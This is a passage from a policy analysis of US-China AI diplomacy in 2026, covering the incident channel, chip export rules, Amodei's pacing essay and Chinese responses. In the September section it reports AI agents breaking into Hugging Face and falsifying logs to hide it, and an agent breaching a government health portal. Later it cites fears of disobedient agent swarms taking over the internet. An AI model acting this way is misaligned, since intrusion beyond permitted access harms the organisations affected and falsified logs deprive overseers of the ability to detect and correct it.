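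In presenting the summit's wider results, each side adapted a shared text for its own audience. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced "historic deals" for American workers and farmers, and said the presidents had agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared this with the Chinese version and found that the two governments meant different things by stability. She writes that Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine, and she thinks the ambiguity is useful to both.

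Singer attributes the change since 2024 to the technology. By the time of the summit, frontier models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Bessent had warned that AI could enable large-scale attacks on American banks. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's findings. If Singer is right, China became more willing to discuss safety because it had more reason to worry, and a friendlier American president only made the discussion easier to arrange.

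Trump had also removed, or at least postponed, Beijing's stated reason for halting nuclear talks in 2024, which was US arms sales to Taiwan. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* reports that he described a pending $14 billion arms package for Taiwan as a "very good negotiating chip" with China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio insisted in June that the sales were not up for negotiation, but the package was still unresolved in November, according to Hindustan Times.

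In July Reuters reported that the two governments planned to hold the AI talks in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Quartz (2026), citing the same sources, reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent would lead the American side. He was far more senior than the officials who went to Geneva, and he also ran the trade negotiations, so he could exchange concessions on one subject for concessions on another. That made it harder to keep AI safety separate from tariffs and chips.

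Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had invited China to talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. They noted that China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, and predicted that the Americans would tighten their controls anyway. This commentary made it easier for Beijing to attend. Chinese readers who had heard in July that a worried America wanted talks and would impose new restrictions regardless would be less likely to see attendance as submission when the restrictions arrived.

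### September's channel and its two names

Before Xi arrived in Washington, two incidents involving AI agents strengthened the case for talks. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA cited both incidents to explain why Washington and Beijing wanted a way to contact each other.

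American rhetoric remained competitive. At the United Nations that month, Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins", the Los Angeles Times reported. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent, meanwhile, spent the weekend before the summit working on an incident channel with Chinese officials. The summit produced two texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), that agree on almost everything except the name of the technology.

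| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Views on risks and benefits of SI | Views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

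The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence. The Chinese text, published a day later, calls it AI throughout. This could have caused a quarrel, since Washington had publicly claimed a concession that was missing from Beijing's text. In 2020, when American officials announced that China was softening on nuclear talks, a Chinese spokesman contradicted them within a day. This time Beijing used its own term in its text, and the dialogue went ahead. The reactions probably differed because accepting that China was moving towards three-way nuclear limits would have affected its security, while a disagreement over a name can go unresolved for years.

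Two definitions of an incident would be a bigger problem, and Berkowitz noted that it was still unclear what would count as an incident. The channel itself may also have been less settled than the texts suggested. In November HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a digest of reports from two Singaporean news outlets, reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to "explore" a notification mechanism. So in September the governments had accepted the idea of notifying each other but had not yet agreed on the terms.

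CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued its working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. McGuire suggested at a panel discussion that these limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said the United States was ahead in AI but China was close enough to think it could catch up. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so the United States, like China, had to be persuaded to do more.

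### November 2026

Bessent set out the American approach in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The speech was blunt about rivalry but made no demand that China would have to be seen to obey.

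Bessent was also privately pressing for tighter chip controls. Sources told Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that Trump had approved action three times but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled. *The Jerusalem Post*, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that Lutnick had warned that new restrictions would start a trade war. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule that the Commerce Department finally issued on 16 November.

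The rule mainly imposed two requirements. Overseas data centres with customers in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba had to identify the end users before they could get advanced chips. Exporters needed licences to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States were exempt. Chinese firms had turned to renting computing power abroad, so the rule restricted a route they were using and tested Beijing's patience much more than a restriction on chips they had already stopped buying would have.

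Trump made his remark about not wanting to insult China that same Monday. HeadTopics' version includes the words "just before you get there." He also said he would make a decision, although his government was announcing one that day. A Chinese official trying to interpret the American posture could have concluded that Trump opposed the rule, that he had approved it but wanted to avoid blame, or that he considered the matter unsettled.

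Beijing protested on Tuesday. Guo called the rule a typical example of economic coercion that departed from what the two countries had agreed, and promised "necessary measures". The Commerce Ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. The rule took effect on Thursday 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Beijing did not say in either warning when or how it would retaliate, so the warnings did not commit it to anything that would have prevented the summit.

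Xi had greeted Trump at Shenzhen airport the evening before, the first time he had done this for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He was returning a courtesy, as Trump had met his plane in September. Their meeting lasted an hour. In the Chinese readout, Xi said that differences the two sides could not resolve for now should be managed constructively, and asked both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI. The readout did not mention chips. Global Times, which can be harsh when Beijing wants it to be, mentioned the new rule briefly, late in a long and cheerful article, then quoted a Chinese scholar who wanted the United States to address the "negative factors it has introduced". This restraint suggests that Beijing did not want the Chinese public to make the meeting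 harder.

The most important claim about AI came from one side only. On 20 November, Bessent said on television that there was an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin signed, as published by Xinhua, doesn't mention AI either.

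Bessent's words leave the scope unclear. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would bar an air defence system from choosing by itself to shoot down an incoming missile, but the second probably would not. The Chinese readout's call for human control of AI could cover power grids and chatbots as well as weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

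Xi may have agreed to Bessent's wording privately while his officials chose a vaguer phrase for publication, or Bessent may have given a military meaning to a general remark. The Lima precedent gives some support to the second possibility, because when China agreed to a sentence about nuclear weapons there in 2024, it published that sentence. Until Beijing publishes Bessent's wording, the Shenzhen understanding is weaker evidence that China has accepted terms than the Lima statement is.

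In the interview, which Reuters reported and AsiaOne carried, Bessent defended the American lead in AI as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and insisted that the military understanding was unrelated to competition. On the same day, he said that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed, according to the Associated Press article *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Neither the Reuters report nor VOA's later article reports any outcome of his planned session with He Lifeng in Shenzhen.

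Trump's statements were just as mixed. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and told reporters at the White House that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". "But whoever wins SI wins," he added (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, Epoch Times). American military policy had not moved towards restraint either. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. A promise to keep humans involved is compatible with such a command, but Beijing has only American statements to go on in judging how the two fit together.

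The chip rule did not disrupt the military contacts either. Officers from both countries were meeting in Shanghai when it took effect, in talks from 18 to 20 November on how to avoid unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said in Washington on 1 December that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China". He also said that the United States insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. The two militaries were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, which differing views within the American administration had slowed. Trump and Xi were to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

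### Who joins whose initiative

In the wider diplomacy of military AI, different countries have sponsored similar texts, which allows a comparison. If states reject proposals mainly because a rival made them, China and the United States would probably each avoid the other's texts, whatever they contain.

In February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary principles. More than 50 states endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. China did endorse a separate "call to action" that the Netherlands offered at the same summit, as did the United States and dozens of other states.

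The later summits don't follow this pattern. In September 2024 South Korea, an American ally like the Netherlands, hosted the second REAIM summit. About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed its "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither China nor the United States did. The texts became more specific with each summit, which may have put governments off more than who was hosting.

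The Seoul blueprint included a clause on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China did not sign it, but two months later Xi affirmed the same principle with Biden. The blueprint was much longer than the statement with Biden, and China may have objected to other parts of it. China may also have valued making the promise directly to the other great power more than joining dozens of small states in signing a document.

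At the United Nations, a change of government in the United States affected its votes on autonomous weapons more than who sponsored the resolutions. Austria led a General Assembly resolution on the subject that passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted for it, China abstained and Russia voted against. In November 2025, under a new government, the United States voted against Austria's latest resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, although Austria was still not a rival.

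The strongest evidence against the idea that governments reject proposals simply because a rival sponsors them concerns civilian AI. In March 2024 the United States sponsored a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and China co-sponsored it. In July, after the awkward meeting in Geneva, China sponsored a resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and the United States co-sponsored it. A rival's sponsorship therefore isn't enough to keep either government away. But neither resolution obliged them to do anything, and refusing would have looked petty to the countries both were courting. The psychologists' finding that people value an offer less when it comes from an adversary may still apply to agreements that require real concessions.

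### Controls, rapport and the pace of talks

The bilateral record can be laid out by what came before each decision and how far China went.

| Date | Posture and measures beforehand | What China did | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Chip controls tightened | Agreed to government talks | Agreeing to meet |
| May 2024 | Biden had called Xi a dictator; controls in force | Sent diplomats who sought relief from controls | Discussing substance |
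| November 2024 | Controls in force; nuclear talks suspended by China | Affirmed human control of nuclear use | Accepting terms |
| 2025 | Race language; controls tightened, then partly relaxed | Published a rival governance plan | No formal dialogue |
| May 2026 | Warm summit; H200 sales allowed | Agreed to a new dialogue | Agreeing to meet |
| September 2026 | Race language; state visit | Agreed to an incident channel | Accepting terms in principle |
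| November 2026 | Chip controls tightened; warm summit | Protested, then called for human control of AI | Terms reported by one side |

China agreed to meet, or kept talking, soon after each of the two tightenings of chip controls that preceded a summit, so new controls do not always stop it from coming to talks. The table does not support the opposite claim that controls bring China to talks, because China also agreed to talk in May 2026, after the rules had been relaxed. These cases also do not show whether China would have accepted more if the controls had been looser.

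Too much else changed in 2026 to credit any one part of the American posture. Trump and Xi met three times in seven months and praised each other lavishly. They were also bargaining over tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and had extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027, so each had reasons unrelated to AI to avoid a rupture. AI agents had also begun breaking into real organisations. All these conditions apply to the last three rows of the table, so those rows are closer to one observation than to three.

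The terms were also undemanding. None of them would have slowed a Chinese AI company or opened a Chinese laboratory to inspection, so the record is evidence only of how posture affects China's willingness to accept undemanding commitments, and the effect seems to have been rather small. Threats and insults might matter much more if Washington asked for concessions that would hurt China. A partial test may come in January. If the truce lapses and the two governments keep building the incident channel, trade will look like a weaker explanation for the progress of 2026. If they abandon the channel too, the dialogue on AI was probably a by-product of the bargaining over tariffs.

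## How officials and analysts on each side read the other's statements

A government that protests against a rival's statement may be offended, or it may want something in return for overlooking the statement. The two kinds of protest sound much the same. Suppose an observer thinks Beijing is equally likely to be offended or bargaining, and that an offended government would protest 95 per cent of the time and a bargaining one 85 per cent. A protest would then raise the chance that Beijing is offended only from 50 to 53 per cent. Silence would lower it to 25 per cent, because a bargaining government is three times as likely to stay quiet as an offended one.

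Analysts can learn more from what a protest objects to, and from what the government does next, than from the number of protests. Press commentary is weaker evidence of official thinking. Chinese state newspapers show what the authorities allow readers to see, while American commentators speak for themselves and often want to change their own government's policy.

### A call to slow down and stay ahead

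On 12 September 2026, twelve days before Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. Chinese readers had some reason to treat it as a guide to American intentions, even though Amodei doesn't speak for the American government. He was asking the government for particular policies towards China, and several of them resembled what it was already doing.

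Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI systems have begun to help build their successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control. And the attack on Hugging Face showed him what a more capable swarm of disobedient agents might do. He thinks such a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

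Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, because otherwise the Chinese projects would overtake them. A six-month lead, for example, would give them up to six months to spend on safety. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he urged Washington to deny China powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. He also wanted better protection against model theft and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

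Amodei wrote that he agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. In an explanation quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he said that Chinese projects would run the safety risks American companies were trying to prevent, and that if they succeeded anyway, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

But Amodei also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes his four levels of possible agreement, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause, which he considered unlikely. He warned that China might break an agreement after democracies had held themselves back, so he insisted on strict verification. In a CBS interview the next day, he said he didn't know whether a common speed limit was possible but that countries should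 try. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that he also called his position on China hawkish and said "even the Chinese" would want a ban on bioterrorism.

An American worried about both safety and China would find the essay consistent, because the American lead leaves room to slow down and protects against cheating. A Chinese reader would notice that the slowdown would preserve that lead.

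### What Beijing objected to

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the English version in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). His Chinese wording was slightly milder and referred to spreading "threat narratives", according to *狠踩大陸AI發展？* on the Taiwanese news site United Daily News. The article also reports that he was answering a Reuters question about whether a Chinese advantage in AI could be a security risk. In the remarks these outlets published, Guo called on all parties to develop AI jointly and didn't mention chips, reject a slowdown or rule out talks. Like the vague threats that Weiss and Dafoe studied, his protest didn't commit Beijing to any action.

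Global Times had been much harsher the day before. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, summarizes the commentary more fully. The commentary said the essay laid out a plan to choke off China's technology first, widen the gap, and then negotiate a conditional joint slowdown. It concluded that the real aim was to protect an American monopoly and shut China out of global AI governance, and that nobody could contain China and discuss AI safety with it at the same time.

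Some of this goes beyond what Amodei wrote. He said his steps did not have to come strictly in order, and he did not propose excluding China from governance, since he wanted an agreement with it. But the commentary was right that he wanted to maintain the gap during a slowdown, and an offer to negotiate over everything else will not reassure a reader who considers that gap illegitimate.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times with a large following, was more generous about Amodei's motives. In *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei wants to make a frontier AI slowdown a cage for China's AI development," 2026), he accepts that the danger from AI is real and that Amodei wants to reduce it, noting that acquaintances who use AI agents install them on a separate computer to protect their passwords. But he thinks Amodei also wants to hold back cheap Chinese models that he can't beat in the market,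 and needs the American government to do it. Hu argues more broadly that AI is still embedded in geopolitics, so a safety proposal has to be judged by how Washington might use it.

Both Hu and Global Times treated loss of control of AI as a shared problem. Americans would be mistaken to read their anger as proof that China doesn't care about the risk, though neither makes policy.

Hu and Global Times objected mostly to measures, listing the limits on chips, distillation and access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Guo's reply was instead about how Americans talk about China, perhaps because the Reuters reporter had asked about that. If the press reflects Beijing's concerns better than Guo's reply does, gentler wording would have removed only part of the complaint.

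Others thought the wording itself did harm. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, argues that it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after calling it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". It cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats, but concedes that leaders may react differently. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of one of Amodei's earlier essays, the American AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz supports export controls but doubts that "an aggressively adversarial framing" leads to good outcomes, which implies that a government could keep the controls without using such language.

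Amodei's record also affected how Chinese readers took his offer. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in early 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that its success made export controls more important. His company, Anthropic, has since described the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI as "among the greatest threats to a successful transition" in a paper on AI leadership in 2028. Hu called Amodei the most anti-China figure in American AI and contrasted him with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had not publicly attacked Chinese open models. Respondents in the Arctic experiments distrusted a hawk's offer for much the same reason.

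The essay did not stop the Chinese government from agreeing with Washington on an incident channel less than two weeks after Guo's protest. Beijing may have been protesting mainly for effect, or it may have cared less about a company's views than about those of Trump, who had rejected the slowdown. The protest did not visibly change Amodei's position either. He praised the channel in November, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still wanted Washington to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

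### How limits look from behind

Chinese scholars quoted in the state press said they wanted rules for AI but objected to rules that would keep China in second place. Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, told Global Times that governance should not "lock in existing technological advantages" or constrain other countries' development. He also warned that a winner-takes-all approach would leave the major powers without basic coordination. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes him alongside an industry analyst, Ma Jihua, who said the United States could not hold back China's progress. Global Times is unlikely to quote a scholar who favours accepting the American lead, so these quotations can't show how common Xin's view is. But Fu Cong took the same view of nuclear limits in 2020, and it matches McGuire's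 account of Chinese military strategists.

An equal slowdown could look unequal from Beijing. Suppose that Chinese companies are six months behind American ones and that both countries agree to work at half speed. A Chinese company that would have taken six months to match the best current American model would now need twelve, even though both sides accepted the same rule. If the United States also tightened chip controls, catching up would take even longer.

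Hu says that Chinese models are only three to six months behind and have the advantage of being cheap. If he believes this, he may object to a freeze more than he would if China were far behind, even though the freeze would lock in a smaller gap. A country that thinks it is about to catch up has the most to lose by stopping just before it does. The same reasoning may apply to China's growing nuclear arsenal.

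American analysts disagree about whether a larger lead would make China more willing to negotiate. McGuire thinks it would, but Bauschard fears that a very large American lead "could look like a closing window" to Beijing. He cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. The danger depends on Beijing believing that AI could be decisive, and American officials encourage that belief when they say that nothing else would matter if China won.

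In a commentary replying to Amodei's argument after DeepSeek's release, the Institute for Law & AI takes a third position, that a truce makes more sense the closer a contest for powerful military technology is. An agreement between near-equals could let both obtain the technology at about the same time and preserve the balance of power. The Cold War offers some support for this argument, since Moscow sought strategic limits when parity was near. How the argument applies to AI is less clear, because each side might also think that one last effort would put it ahead.

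The column in The New Indian Express criticises Amodei's priorities using Roussel and colleagues' model, in which greater fear of catastrophe stops a trailing state from racing. It points out that Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing accident information with Beijing, though sharing information is more likely to change China's view of the danger. Paragraph counts are a crude measure of priorities, but the column is right that accident information matters here, since an American government could offer it without giving up any of its lead.

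### What Washington hears from Beijing

Chinese officials describe their own policy as cooperative. Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, told a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026 that China was helping other countries share the benefits of AI and wanted everyone to take part. Xi has promoted a governance framework among developing countries and presented China as a pioneer of open models.

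When the Chinese premier proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in 2025, the White House had just promised to counter Chinese influence in such bodies, so Washington had reason to see the proposal as a bid for influence even before its details were settled. An American official could reasonably suspect that a forum with many members friendly to Beijing would spend more time criticising export controls than writing safety rules. But if Washington treats every Chinese proposal as a bid for influence, it will not examine any of them on their merits.

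Chinese officials also use some of the same words differently. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay the day after Amodei's. He warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security, and accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. Given his role, he was probably thinking of the stability of party rule, which could alarm an American reader looking for a partner in AI safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so two delegations can agree that they want it but have quite different dangers in mind.

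Distillation makes the distrust worse. According to The Decoder, American companies say Chinese laboratories have used it to copy their models' abilities without permission, and OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have condemned the practice. An official who believes these complaints may ask why the same laboratories would respect a treaty. Shultz argues that distillation is a commercial problem and that Amodei presents it as a threat to national security. Hu also sees a commercial motive in the crackdown on distillation, which he� says helps expensive American models compete with cheaper ones.

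It is uncertain how much China gains from following American companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the leaders. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind another rider, because distillation is only one of the ways to benefit. Engineers also read published research and use methods that others have proved, which breaks no rules. A complaint that treats the whole benefit as theft will therefore seem false to many Chinese engineers.

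Some Americans reject an agreement whatever Beijing says. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, from a partisan newsletter, responds that nobody could inspect AI development across a country as large and closed as China, so any agreement would slow only the United States. It cites the Paris climate agreement, under which it says America made immediate sacrifices while China bought time. The comparison is weak because countries chose their own targets under that agreement instead of negotiating a common limit. The objection about inspection would be the same even if China's offer were sincere, so no change in Chinese posture could answer it.

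The more serious form of this distrust is about what inspectors can measure. Satellites could count missiles, as the column in The New Indian Express points out, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improving AI would require a way to measure that speed, and he concedes that companies might find ways round limits on the resources they use. An American who opposes such a limit for this reason could still support a rule that each side can check, or one that the other side could break without doing much harm, such as an agreement to report accidents.

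### "Losing to China" as a constraint on American leaders

Trump opposed even Amodei's version of a slowdown, which would preserve the American lead. He called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, accepted that AI needed "guardrails" but said that losing the American edge would threaten national security. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued instead that companies worried about their own models could slow down by themselves.

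The Shanghai news site Guancha reported on these disagreements in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026). The headline is a complaint that Americans bring up China whether or not they want to slow AI down. The article stresses what the two camps have in common, though a foreign government might have seen a divided Washington as an opportunity. Amodei wanted to slow down without losing the lead, and Trump refused to slow down for fear of losing it, so neither was offering Beijing the chance to catch up.

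Members of Congress have organised around the threat from China for several years, and in January 2023 the House set up a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In *Who's Afraid of the PRC?*, Kuntz (2024) traces this concern to Chinese espionage, intellectual property theft, repression of Uyghurs and conduct in the South China Sea, and to Trump's first presidency. She writes that American policymakers admit AI carries risks but almost always treat losing to China as the greater one.

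American technology companies have found it useful to argue that the United States is in an AI race with China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that restricting facial recognition could put American companies behind Chinese ones. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "must win the AI war". Samm Sacks, an analyst at the think tank New America, described the effect on policy as "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects these examples and acknowledges that some people who make the argument sincerely believe it.

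An American president who wants to accept limits must therefore persuade people that the country is far enough ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked policy specialists in Washington how far ahead would be enough, and none could give a clear answer. She thinks the fear is now largely psychological. A measured lead in one field doesn't relieve it, because anyone can point to another field in which China seems strong.

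Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, examines several of these supposed strengths and finds that most have little to do with the most advanced models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but most of it goes to industry, and cheap power can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese laboratories lack. Few Chinese-born researchers have returned home, either. Of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Her comparison is most persuasive for a slowdown of a year or two, because power and talent might matter much more over a decade.

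ChinaTalk's estimate leads to a similar conclusion for a different reason. Suppose Chinese laboratories gain six months by following American companies. If American companies held back each new model for six months of safety tests, Chinese laboratories would also wait six months longer for something to follow, and the gap between the two countries' best models might hardly change. In that case, Washington could slow down more without China's agreement than either Trump or Amodei supposes, and could start with a visible act of restraint instead of a demand. This depends on how much Chinese companies gain by following, and on how quickly they would advance without anyone to follow.

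Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had released the first powerful chatbot in 2022 and American efforts were a year or two behind. Being second would have disadvantages, so there is a case for letting concern about China influence policy. But the thought experiment does not show how large a lead is enough, which a president would have to decide before accepting any limit.

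### Whether talk of a race creates one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has argued for years that describing AI development as a race can help bring one about. According to a Transformer article based on a paper he co-wrote, the race story may rest on misconceptions about China's aims, and it appears to have distorted the debate in both countries and undermined cooperation.

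The argument is a version of Jervis's spiral model. American companies and officials say that China is racing to build the most powerful AI, and Washington responds by restricting chip exports and spending more on military AI. Beijing sees this as an attempt to hold China down and works harder to build its own chips and models. Americans then cite that work as proof that they were right. China's decision to favour its own chips over large imports of Nvidia's H200 fits this account, although a country that simply wanted to be self-sufficient would have done the same.

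Some evidence suggests that the first step went further than the facts supported. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and one of its members said that China was "racing towards AGI". In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report and found nothing to support that claim. He also examined the 2017 Chinese plan that Americans often cite, which aims for world leadership in AI by 2030. Its target for the industry was about $190 billion, less than one market forecast for the United States. He read this as ordinary industrial ambition. But a plan from 2017 is poor evidence of what Chinese laboratories want in 2026, after two years in which they have come much closer to the American frontier.

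The main reply is that the two countries would be competing whatever anyone called it. By Transformer's own account, American fears of losing a race took hold after the Chinese plan appeared. Bauschard thinks Amodei's case against China is vague, but agrees that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues, because it needs cyber defences and modern weapons. Hu's pride in how close Chinese models have come suggests that he doesn't think China was forced into the contest. Anthropic argues that ending the competition for the lead too early would be more dangerous than continuing it. The Decoder reports Anthropic's forecast that near-parity would produce a close race in which safety standards erode, while closing loopholes in the chip controls could give America a lead of 12 to 24 months.

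Both sides of this dispute can be partly right if they mean different things by a race. Countries compete for markets and military strength without anyone persuading them to. A race to superintelligence, in which each side cuts corners on safety because it believes the winner will dominate the loser, depends much more on that belief. Trump's "whoever wins AI, wins" describes this second kind of race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, such a belief narrows the range of conditions under which both states would pause. The model can't show whether a slogan creates the belief or only reflects one that leaders on both sides already hold.

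Recent history cannot easily settle the question either, because race talk and chip controls have coincided since October 2022. The period from 2017 until then would be more useful to study, because Beijing heard a good deal about an AI race but did not yet face broad limits on AI chips. If its internal documents from those years show planners raising their ambitions in response to American speeches, Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument would gain much stronger support. Even then, it would be hard to attribute the change to the speeches alone, because American sanctions on the Chinese technology company Huawei began in 2019.

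## Coercive diplomacy: how pressure can be framed so that a rival can still agree

A government pressing a rival must choose what to demand, threaten and promise. Most research on these choices concerns American threats against much weaker countries. China can retaliate far more effectively than those countries could, so their cases are more useful for explaining why demands fail than for predicting how Beijing would respond to one about AI.

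### The parts of a coercive demand

Thomas Schelling observed that "stop or I'll shoot" implies a promise not to shoot if the other person stops, as Pauly (2025) recalls in *The Art of Coercion*. A coercive demand therefore contains an assurance, whether or not the sender states it. In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, George and Simons explain that the sender also has to decide what to demand, whether to set a deadline or create urgency in some other way, what punishment to threaten, and whether to add a reward. NATO's 1979 missile decision, for example, gave Moscow about four years to agree to limits before the missiles arrived.

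Assurances and rewards are easy to confuse. A landlord gives an assurance when he promises not to evict a tenant who pays the rent. If he also offers to repaint the flat, that is a reward, but it doesn't help much if the tenant expects to be evicted even after paying.

An ultimatum combines a specific demand, a deadline and a threat. George and Simons also describe milder approaches. A government can announce that it will increase the pressure step by step, or it can make a demand, take one limited step and wait for a reaction. The American chip rule of November 2026 was none of these, because Washington did not publicly ask China for anything in return for withholding the rule.

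Asking for more also makes the target more determined to refuse. George and Simons think a demand is most likely to succeed when the sender cares more about the issue than the target does. They consider it easiest to get the target to stop something it has begun, harder to make it undo what it has already achieved, and hardest to make it change its own government.

George used the term "coercive diplomacy" only for responses to something an adversary has already started. He called it blackmail when a state used threats to take something of value from a victim. An American demand for information about Chinese AI projects could fit either term. Washington would say it was responding to a dangerous activity, and Beijing would say it had never owed anyone this information. The distinction matters in practice because George and Simons found that a state making a demand wins more support abroad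 when it can appeal to a recognised rule, and no such rule exists for training AI.

### The assurance dilemma

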